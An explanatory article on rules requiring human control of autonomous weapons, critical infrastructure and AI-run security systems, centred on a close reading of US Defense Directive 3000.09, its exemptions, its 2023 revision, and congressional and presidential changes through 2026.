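# Human control requirements for weapons, critical infrastructure and AI-run security systems

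## What does it mean to require human control of a machine?

Human control requirements are rules that require whoever builds, buys or operates a machine to keep a person in charge of some of what it does. Governments have written them mostly for weapons, the command of nuclear forces, and critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would endanger life or the economy), where a machine's errors can kill people or cut off essential services. Whether similar rules should cover AI that guards buildings and computer networks is a newer question. "Human control" is a loose phrase in all of these debates, so two rules that use it can require quite different things, and a machine can comply with one while breaking the other.

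### Machines that act and machines that advise

Automation is a broader idea than autonomy. It means that a machine does a job a person would otherwise do, often by following rules written beforehand. Autonomy, as most control rules use the word, concerns whether a person has to do anything before the machine acts. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define it as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By that definition, even a very simple device can be autonomous. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, gives the examples of a landmine and a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches and run without a person once someone has set them, but their tasks carry very different risks. He concludes that calling a whole machine "autonomous" means little until one names the task.

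Autonomy also does not require machine learning, the technique behind most of what people now call AI. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, can circle over a region for up to nine hours, compare the signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and attack a match with no further human input. Conventional software is enough for this, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, so a control rule that applied only to machine learning would not cover the Harpy.

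A decision-support system recommends a target or an action and leaves the decision to a person. This can give the person less control than it sounds. In air combat beyond visual range, as Scharre and Horowitz describe it, a computer identifies possible targets and the pilot has no visual image of them. The pilot weighs the radar data together with altitude, speed, identification signals and a general sense of the situation, then decides whether to fire. That decision relies almost entirely on information from instruments, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

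### One gun, three arrangements

The standard terms for a human's role are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", where the loop is the cycle from detecting something to acting on it. A single weapon can illustrate all three.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that the US Navy first put on a ship in 1980. It is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past its other defences. In the Red Sea, the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, which cites CNN. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file describes the gun as performing every step by itself, from searching for a target to judging whether it has destroyed it. The computer's test for a threat is fairly crude. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy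 in Weapon Systems* (2017), the system fires only if an object is getting closer, its predicted path hits the ship, and its speed is within a set range, which the crew can adjust.

**Human in the loop** means that the machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action. If the gun is set up this way, the radar finds an incoming missile and the computer works out where to aim, but the gun does not fire until an operator gives the order. If the operator is slow, or six missiles arrive at once, the ship may be hit before the gun fires.

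**Human on the loop** means the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Once the operator switches the Phalanx to automatic mode, it fires at whatever passes its test. Accounts differ on how common this is. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on such weapons in 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a person normally controls the gun directly and turns on the automatic mode when there are more threats than a human could track. SIPRI assumed that last-resort guns of this type run under supervision as standard, but said public information was too scarce for detailed comparison.

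The supervisor has very little time. The Navy lists a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, so continuous fire empties the gun in about 20 seconds. Scharre and Horowitz accept that the people watching such systems may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement, though they can stop later ones. An episode from the 1991 Gulf War seems to illustrate this. *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* on Fandom's Military Wiki, a weak source, says the frigate's Phalanx was in an automatic mode when it locked onto chaff, the radar-confusing decoy material that the battleship Missouri had just launched against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx fired one burst, and four rounds hit Missouri, injuring nobody. The War Zone reports that Jarrett did not fire on the missile itself because it was out of range, which is consistent with a burst at the chaff but does not confirm one.

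**Human out of the loop** means that the machine acts by itself and nobody can intervene. SIPRI found that all air defence systems are meant to operate under supervision, so for the Phalanx this case is hypothetical. It would arise, with no change to the software, if the gun were mounted on an uncrewed boat and left in automatic mode, and the radio link were cut. Engineers can plan for the loss of a link. Published details of Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle it shuts itself off when the link to the operator fails.

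Even with people aboard, whether they are "on" or "out of" the loop can depend on reaction time. SIPRI describes a German vehicle-protection system that reacts in under a thousandth of a second. The crew could switch it off between attacks but could not stop an individual shot.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counts both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons as autonomous. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone deploys it, there is a period when it can apply force without direct human approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, written for the US Congress, matches the three loop terms to three US weapon classes. The match is only rough, because the "in the loop" class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which the operator aims at a chosen target but may be unable to recall.

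People on opposite sides of the weapons debate dislike terms like "human in the loop". Horowitz thinks they falsely imply continuous oversight, which even ordinary missiles lack. Roff, a researcher who worked with the campaign group Article 36, said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that talk of humans in a loop sidesteps the difficulties of autonomy. Both objections have merit, but officials and engineers still use the terms.

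### Four things a rule can demand

It helps to set aside the word "control" and look at what a rule would make somebody do.

A rule can require **approval of each action**. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that detects people, can be set to work this way. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, first designed it to carry out every step on its own, but added safeguards because prospective buyers reportedly worried about mistakes. In the strictest of its three modes, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

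A rule can demand **supervision with the power to stop**. This works only if the supervisor can see what the machine is doing, has a working way to halt it, and has time to use it. The vehicle-protection systems meet the first two conditions at best, and they leave the supervisor too little time to intervene.

A rule can demand **limits built into the design**, so that the machine cannot do certain things regardless of who is supervising it. The Phalanx's speed band and Trophy's shutdown are limits of this kind. Designers can also restrict the area, the duration or the type of target. Such limits work at machine speed, which approval and supervision cannot, but they only cover situations that somebody foresaw.

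A rule can also demand **a named person who answers for the result**. This has no effect while the machine is acting, but a commander who will have to explain a mistaken attack has a reason to ask how the weapon behaves before authorising its use.

A system can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile for use where communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its seeker then uses image-recognition software to find a target. Nobody can call the missile back, so it fails any demand that a supervisor be able to stop it. Whether it meets a demand for approval depends on whether approving the launch counts as approving the target. Yet a person is accountable throughout, which in Horowitz's view is what matters. The reverse could also happen. An operator might click "approve" on every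 alert in a long shift, and the organisation might afterwards treat the software's output as the decision and hold nobody responsible.

Meeting a requirement for human control does not guarantee a good result. During a 1996 exercise, the crew of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri were supposed to identify a US attack aircraft and then fire their Phalanx gun at the target it was towing, but they shot down the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected and survived. Investigators first suspected a mechanical fault in the gun and then traced the accident to human error, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

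The best-known phrases in this field are ambiguous about which of the four they mean. "Meaningful human control", which Article 36 coined and UN delegates have debated since, could involve any of them. The US military standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a human to approve each engagement.

### What AI-managed security infrastructure is

The same four demands can apply to AI-managed security infrastructure, which here means guarding, door, identity and network-defence systems in which AI decides on protective actions or carries them out. Only some of these systems are weapons.

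*Armed perimeter systems.* DODAAM has reportedly exported its Super aEgis II gun turret to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and some critical infrastructure. SIPRI reports a claimed range for detecting a person of 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. Turrets like this recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, so a mistaken shot could kill a maintenance worker or a lost traveller. As of 2017, DODAAM said that all its customers kept the turret in the mode that requires human approval to fire.

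An electronic door controller reads a badge, a code or a face, checks it against a list of permissions and releases the lock. With AI, the system can also suspend a badge because its use looks odd, such as two entries at distant sites within minutes, or lock down a whole floor. A wrongly suspended badge might keep a nurse out of a drug storeroom during an emergency. A mistaken lockdown might trap people in a burning building, and a door released by mistake might let in an intruder. Much also depends on the type of lock, because a fail-safe lock opens when power or control is lost and a fail-secure lock stays shut.

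Automatic action is already routine in managing logins and permissions. Microsoft sells a service that passes a risk level to the access rules at each sign-in. If a rule's conditions match, the system can ask for a second proof of identity or block the person, without needing an administrator to review the case. Microsoft warns that blocking sometimes stops legitimate users from doing what they need to. At worst, a badly configured rule can lock out every administrator, including those who could correct it, so Microsoft recommends exempting a few emergency "break-glass" accounts.

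*Automatic network defence.* Software that watches a network can stop a program, block an address or disconnect a computer from the network when it detects signs of an attack. The argument for letting it act alone is similar to the one for the Phalanx, because an intruder's code can spread faster than an analyst can read an alert. A false alarm on an office laptop interrupts one person's work for an afternoon, but on operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers) it could leave plant operators unable to see or adjust the machinery.

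A single setting can determine whether software of this kind advises or acts. Tenable's *5.2.2.8 (L2) Ensure 'sign-in risk' is blocked for medium and high risk* reproduces an item from a security benchmark for Microsoft accounts. It tells organisations to run the blocking rule in "report-only" mode first, to see which ordinary behaviour triggers it, and then to switch blocking on.

### How much force a rule has

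Rules about human control come in several legal forms, and the form decides who must obey and who can change the rule.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | What backs it | How it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | States that join | Diplomatic pressure, sometimes courts | Agreement among the parties; a state may also withdraw |
| Statute | Everyone the law names | Courts and penalties; for agencies, also the legislature's control of money | A new vote of the legislature |
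| Executive directive | Officials and forces under the authority that issued it | Internal discipline and refusal of approvals | The same authority, or its successor, rewrites it |
| Technical standard | Those who adopt it, or whom a law, regulator or customer obliges to | Failed audits, lost certification | The standards body revises it |
| Guidance, including political declarations | Nobody in law | Reputation | The issuer revises it, or people stop following it |
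| Contract | The parties that signed | Damages or termination | The parties renegotiate |

Human control requirements on a single subject can take several forms at once. US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an executive directive. Congress has added statutes that, according to the Congressional Research Service, require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the directive or waives part of it, but the requirement for human judgment is still in the directive itself. Abroad, the United States promotes a legally non-binding political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

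A rule's form also doesn't indicate whether it calls for more or less human approval. The benchmark that Tenable reproduces is a technical standard, and it recommends less, with the machine blocking medium- and high-risk sign-ins without waiting for anyone. But it also recommends a trial period and break-glass accounts, which set a limit in advance and provide a way back in after a mistake.

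## What does Directive 3000.09 require?

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. It applies to every part of the department and covers weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest the department has published.

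The directive sets design, testing and training requirements for every weapon it covers. Some weapons also need approval from three top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The need for this senior review depends first on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

### Who picks the target

An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Other kinds of independence do not make a weapon autonomous under this definition. For example, Gregory Allen pointed out in a 2022 CSIS commentary that a hypersonic missile is not autonomous just because it adjusts its own flight path.

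An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** lets its operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, including when the weapon fails. It is still an autonomous weapon, and it needs senior review unless it is exempt.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. Crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on, so careful planning, rather than anything in the missile, may enforce the operator's choice.

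The first definition depends on what a weapon *can* do and the last on how somebody *intends* to use it, so some weapons seem to fit both. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out an entire attack by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. A question in the directive's flow chart is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one, so intention seems to take precedence. To hold people to that intention, the directive requires combatant commanders (the officers who direct US forces in operations) to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories.

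### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Research Service takes judgment to mean that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. On that reading, a commander could meet the standard by studying an area, learning how the weapon picks its targets and then launching it, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

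Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase does not appear in it. Senior officers have publicly misstated this. Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, as saying in 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen replied to Pelini that no such requirement existed in this or any other department policy. The mistake could have caused practical problems, because Pelini's office was responsible for developing counter-drone defences, some of which the directive exempts even from senior review.

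Official statements have prolonged the confusion. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

The directive also does not ban any type of weapon in advance, not even autonomous weapons that target people. Officials can refuse a particular design, and the service may not then develop or field it.

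### What designers have to build in

The design duties apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, including those exempt from senior review. A weapon must:

- function as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- complete engagements within a time, an area and any other relevant limits that match what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing;
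- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures;
- have safety features, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity suited to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do;
- use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can see into, audit and explain;
- have an interface that trained operators readily understand, for example because it shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform;
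- give operators transparent feedback on its status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.

The limits on time and place come closest to a prohibition. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes them to mean that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, so he knows the text well but is hardly a detached critic. His reading seems right, but the directive gives no figure in hours or kilometres. The limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend, which could be several days over a large region.

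A munition that is out of radio contact when it reaches its limits cannot get operator input, so it has to end the engagement. The deactivation requirement covers procedures for switching the system's functions on and off, but does not guarantee that anyone can recall a missile in flight. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's five AI ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The wording does not make clear whether a person has to be able to do this or whether the weapon may do it itself.

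The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly states that the goal is not the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

Directive 3000.09 relies mainly on two of the four things a control rule can demand: limits built into the design and named officials. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator chooses the target, and a supervised weapon qualifies for the exemptions only if a person can stop it. A military service could field a weapon that meets neither condition if the senior officials agreed.

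### Exclusions and exemptions

The directive does not apply to excluded systems. Exempt weapons are exempt only from the senior review, so their makers must still meet the design requirements, carry out the testing and obtain a legal review.

The directive excludes seven things:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities;
- unarmed platforms, whether people operate them remotely or from on board, and whether they are autonomous or semi-autonomous;
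- unguided munitions;
- munitions that the operator guides manually, such as laser- or wire-guided ones;
- mines;
- unexploded explosive ordnance;
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The first of these is probably the most consequential. Software that breaks into an enemy's network, chooses which machines to disable and disables them might do serious damage with nobody approving the individual steps. The directive would not require its designers to allow for human judgment, limit where it spreads or provide a way to turn it off. Allen describes cyber weapons as exempt, which understates this, because an exempt weapon would still have to meet those requirements. The directive does cover autonomous radio jammers, which also disable equipment without explosives, and exempts them only from the senior review.

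Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the 2012 version already excluded cyber systems and that several other policies governed them. He said the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time". This explains why the department thought the exclusion harmless, but it doesn't show that the other policies impose the same requirements. The exclusion also means that the directive doesn't cover AI that defends networks.

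There are four exemptions from senior review. They cover:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, applying force of any kind, that have no mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people) for local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. The defence must be either static defence of installations with personnel, including networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere, or onboard or networked defence of platforms with personnel on board.
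3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend operationally deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, in accordance with the department's separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

The exemption for supervised defence covers weapons like the Phalanx. Allen notes that dozens of militaries already use such missile defences and that they are broadly accepted. The conditions are meant to limit the exemption to similar uses. A "time-critical" attack leaves too little time for a person to respond, and a "saturation" attack involves too many threats at once. The exemption covers only weapons that target materiel, which excludes those that select people as targets. Mistakes could still harm people, since Scharre counts aircraft and vehicles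 among the permitted targets and either may have a crew.

The Department of Defense's earlier *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited this exemption to static defence of manned installations and onboard defence of manned platforms. Scharre explains that the weapon therefore had to be near people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text dropped that condition. It also added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so the Navy could now put a supervised missile-defence system on an uncrewed ship without senior approval. Scharre points out that this new exemption omits the wording about local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. That leaves room for argument about how far from the ship, and how early, such a weapon may strike.

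Supervision from a distance depends on a communications link. The directive has no separate rule for what a supervised weapon must do if the link fails, but its definitions suggest one. The operator must be able to intervene even when the weapon has failed, and the glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a gun on an uncrewed boat that kept choosing targets after losing contact would not count as supervised and would need senior review. It would still be exempt from that review if it were designed to shut itself off when it lost contact.

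### A gun, a drone and a list of targets

When the Phalanx missile-defence gun on a crewed warship is in automatic mode, it selects and engages targets without further input, so it is an autonomous weapon. If the crew can stop it in time, it is also operator-supervised. It protects a crewed ship, fires at equipment, and responds to attacks that leave almost no time to react. A new gun of this kind would therefore qualify for the second exemption and skip senior review, even if it also had a mode that waits for an order to fire. It is harder to judge whether the crew can stop the gun before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", because it fires so quickly. The directive gives no figure for acceptable damage or for the time a supervisor needs.

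A gun turret at a US base that selected and shot intruders on its own under a guard's supervision would need senior review, because the exemption for supervised autonomous weapons covers only materiel targets. If the turret had no automatic mode and fired only at people a guard had selected, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, is a drone that circles over an area before it attacks. Suppose an operator tells one to attack any radar of a certain model within a given area. Under Directive 3000.09, the munition is autonomous because the operator has not selected a specific target group. The glossary defines that as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a type or model of target does not qualify. No exemption fits an offensive explosive weapon of this kind, so it needs senior review. Giving an operator a video feed and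 an abort button would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

If the operator instead picked one radar on a screen and the munition homed in on it, the munition would be semi-autonomous, even if it lost contact on the way. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive's definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks as members of the group the operator selected. Similar cases seem likely to be common against a moving enemy.

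**Targeting software that ranks targets for an officer** is a decision-support system, and its classification depends on whether it is part of a weapon system. If it is separate from any weapon, the directive probably does not apply, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If it is part of a weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly allows a machine to point out possible targets and rank selected ones while an operator makes the decision. The design and testing duties then apply, but the senior review does not.

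Neither classification depends on how carefully the officer checks the list. An officer who approves the top entry every few seconds is still selecting the target. The training and interface duties might discourage this if the software counts as part of a weapon, but the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a second source of information. If the software passes its choice straight to a weapon that then fires, the two together would select and engage the target without further input, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that plans and carries out several steps of an operation would fall.

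### The munition goes to senior review

Of the three cases, only the loitering munition clearly needs senior review. If the Army wants to build it, research and early experiments can go ahead without approval. The first review must come before "formal development", which begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The second must come before "fielding", or making the weapon available for operational use. Testing and exercises do not count as fielding, but sending a prototype into operational use does.

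At each stage three officials must approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon. They verify different things at the two stages.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
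| Human judgment | The design has what commanders and operators need to exercise it | The system, its interfaces, the doctrine and the training have demonstrably allowed it, along with careful and lawful use |
| Limits | The design completes engagements within limits of time, area and other conditions, and otherwise ends them or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
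| Failure and interference | The design addresses and minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and monitoring can spot changes in environment, data inputs and use that might cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
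| Operators | No separate item | Training and doctrine are adequate, in use and under periodic review; the interface is understandable, shows status and has clear on and off procedures |
| AI, if used | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and its plan for responsible AI | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

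In the first review, officials would ask how the munition's design keeps it inside the chosen area and what it does if a civilian radar resembles a military one. In the second, they would look for proof from tests and training. Officials can also check a weapon against the plan for responsible AI, but some of the guidance the plan promised may not exist yet. Of the plan's 64 efforts, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office report covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

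The directive sets up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers, to support the three officials. A service can also ask the group whether its weapon needs senior review. If the service concludes that an exemption applies, acquisition rules are supposed to make it document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre writes that the older process did not require this documentation. Human Rights Watch (2023) still found it unclear which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs review.

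**Legal review** is a separate requirement that also applies to exempt weapons. Department lawyers must address whether acquiring or modifying the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

**Testing** requirements also apply to every weapon the directive covers. Engineers must check the hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions and look for unanticipated behaviour. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that they can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After initial operational testing, they must run suitable tests on any further change to show that it has not weakened critical safety features.

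The Army would need a new senior review if a later version of the munition had algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that differed so substantially that they fell outside the original approval. This partly addresses Allen's 2022 concern that the barrier could become insurmountable if every retraining of a machine-learning model triggered the full process. Under the 2023 text, a retrained model needs testing, but it needs new senior approval only if the difference is substantial. The directive doesn't give a measure of "substantial".

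**The waiver** allows the department to skip senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any official who takes part in the reviews may request it, and the deputy secretary of defense decides. The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. But the waiver covers only the senior review. The design duties, the testing and the services' separate duty to obtain a legal review are in other parts of the directive and still apply.

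The tests that officials must apply are public, but there is no public example of a decision, and it is unknown how often weapons have gone through this review process. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through it. Human Rights Watch reports that in January 2023 a department official, asked about reviews under the 2012 text, would not comment on individual weapons. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) a similar answer that September.

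### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 version contained the same phrase about human judgment, nearly the same definitions, and a senior review at the same two stages. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs has since replaced the chairman as one of the signatories. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added the flow chart and the working group without imposing major new limits.

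Several changes made the policy stricter. The 2012 text limited engagements in time but not in area. It also didn't define "specific target group", which made it easier to argue that "any tank of this model" was a group an operator had selected. The new text adds references to the AI principles, as well as duties to document exemptions and to seek fresh approval for substantially modified weapons. The senior officials must now verify 14 items, up from 11.

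Other changes loosened the directive, including the wider exemptions for defence. The department's measures once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The old waiver expressly excluded the legal review, and the new one does not. Because the directive requires a legal review elsewhere, the change may only mean that senior officials no longer have to verify it in urgent cases.

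The 2012 text also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits this requirement. Its definitions preserve most of the protection, because a weapon intended to pick new targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and would usually need senior review. This is less direct than a design rule, and it depends on somebody classifying the weapon correctly.

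Outside readers disagreed about the purpose of the rewrite. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to make it easier to add autonomous weapons to the arsenal. Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks and saw no radical change from 2012. Klare's reading fits the new exemptions and the clearer route to approval. It fits less well with the limits on area and the narrower definition of a target group, which make it harder for a military service to avoid the review by calling a weapon semi-autonomous.

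## How firmly does the US rule bind, and how is it changing?

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order from the Pentagon's leaders. Staff and officers follow it because their superiors can discipline them or refuse to approve their weapons, but the same leaders can change it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Ashton Carter issued the 2012 version as deputy secretary of defense, and the deputy secretary now decides on waivers. The department rewrote the directive in 2023 without needing a vote in Congress. In a Department of Defense article, an official called the result "a clarification, not a major change", although the new text let the Navy put a supervised missile-defence gun on an uncrewed ship without senior review.

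Outsiders have little power to enforce the directive, because an internal directive generally gives private people no right to sue over a breach. If the Army labelled a drone semi-autonomous to avoid senior review, and the drone then picked its own targets, a campaign group probably could not get a court to order the missing review. The law of war would apply to the drone with or without the directive.

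The directive is still a serious obstacle for the manager of a weapons programme, because any one of three senior officials can stop the weapon. It offers much less protection if the department's leaders or the president want a different rule.

### What Congress has added

So far Congress has mostly demanded information. Three of its annual defence authorization acts impose duties connected with the directive:

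- The act for fiscal 2024 (section 251) gives the secretary of defense 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons.
- The act for fiscal 2025 (section 1066) requires a yearly report to those committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through the end of 2029.
- The act for fiscal 2026 (section 1061) requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

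These three duties help Congress find out what the department has done, but Congress would still have to pass a law or withhold money to reverse a change. The yearly report may be the most useful, because senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them. But the report goes to the committees, so voters may never see it.

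The duty to report changes also has a gap. The department could change what the directive permits by reinterpreting it, without altering its text. For example, officials might start to accept "any tank in this valley" as a specific target group that an operator has selected. More weapons would then count as semi-autonomous and skip senior review. It is doubtful that the secretary would have to report this.

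Congress has also begun to regulate the Pentagon's use of AI more broadly. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal 2026 act set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on the evaluation, governance and risks of advanced AI, and ordered a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses. Neither measure specifies what a person must do before a weapon fires.

### The president's order to rewrite the directive

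On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version. It may be late, or it may have issued one without making it public, in which case the defence committees should have received notice. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", so some of the new policy may stay secret even if the rest is published.

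The memorandum only roughly describes what the update should say. The new directive must promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it must fit four policy pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two mainly direct agencies to obtain the best commercial AI quickly and from several suppliers. The other two are more relevant to human control, but less than their names suggest.

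The **assurance** pillar requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to correct it as needed. The definition doesn't require correction in time to stop a particular attack. Engineers who studied the results of each day's drone strikes and adjusted the software overnight could argue that the drones were controllable, even though nobody could have called off any of the strikes. The pillar also requires AI to operate in line with existing law and policy, which includes the directive's standard of human judgment for as long as the directive contains it.

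The memorandum's passage on accountability forbids agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. The obligations concern speech, privacy and constitutional rights, and the passage doesn't specify who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

The memorandum never mentions human judgment over the use of force. It mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors have little regard for it. The new directive could therefore keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", strengthen it or drop it without clearly contradicting the president's instructions.

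A separate order, NSPM-11, may matter more for software that protects networks, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The order required the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a policy within 90 days on AI in national security systems, roughly the computer systems the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons. The policy should follow the AI rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate.

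NSPM-11 also repealed National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI* describes the 2024 memorandum as requiring a framework for AI governance and risk management in national security. The repeal also covers "associated guidance", which presumably includes that framework. If so, the old rules lapsed at least 90 days before new ones were due.

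The privacy group EPIC objected within days. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum states in its final section that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. This clause is standard in presidential memoranda, so it isn't a sign of bad faith, but it leaves enforcement of the pillars to the president and his officials.

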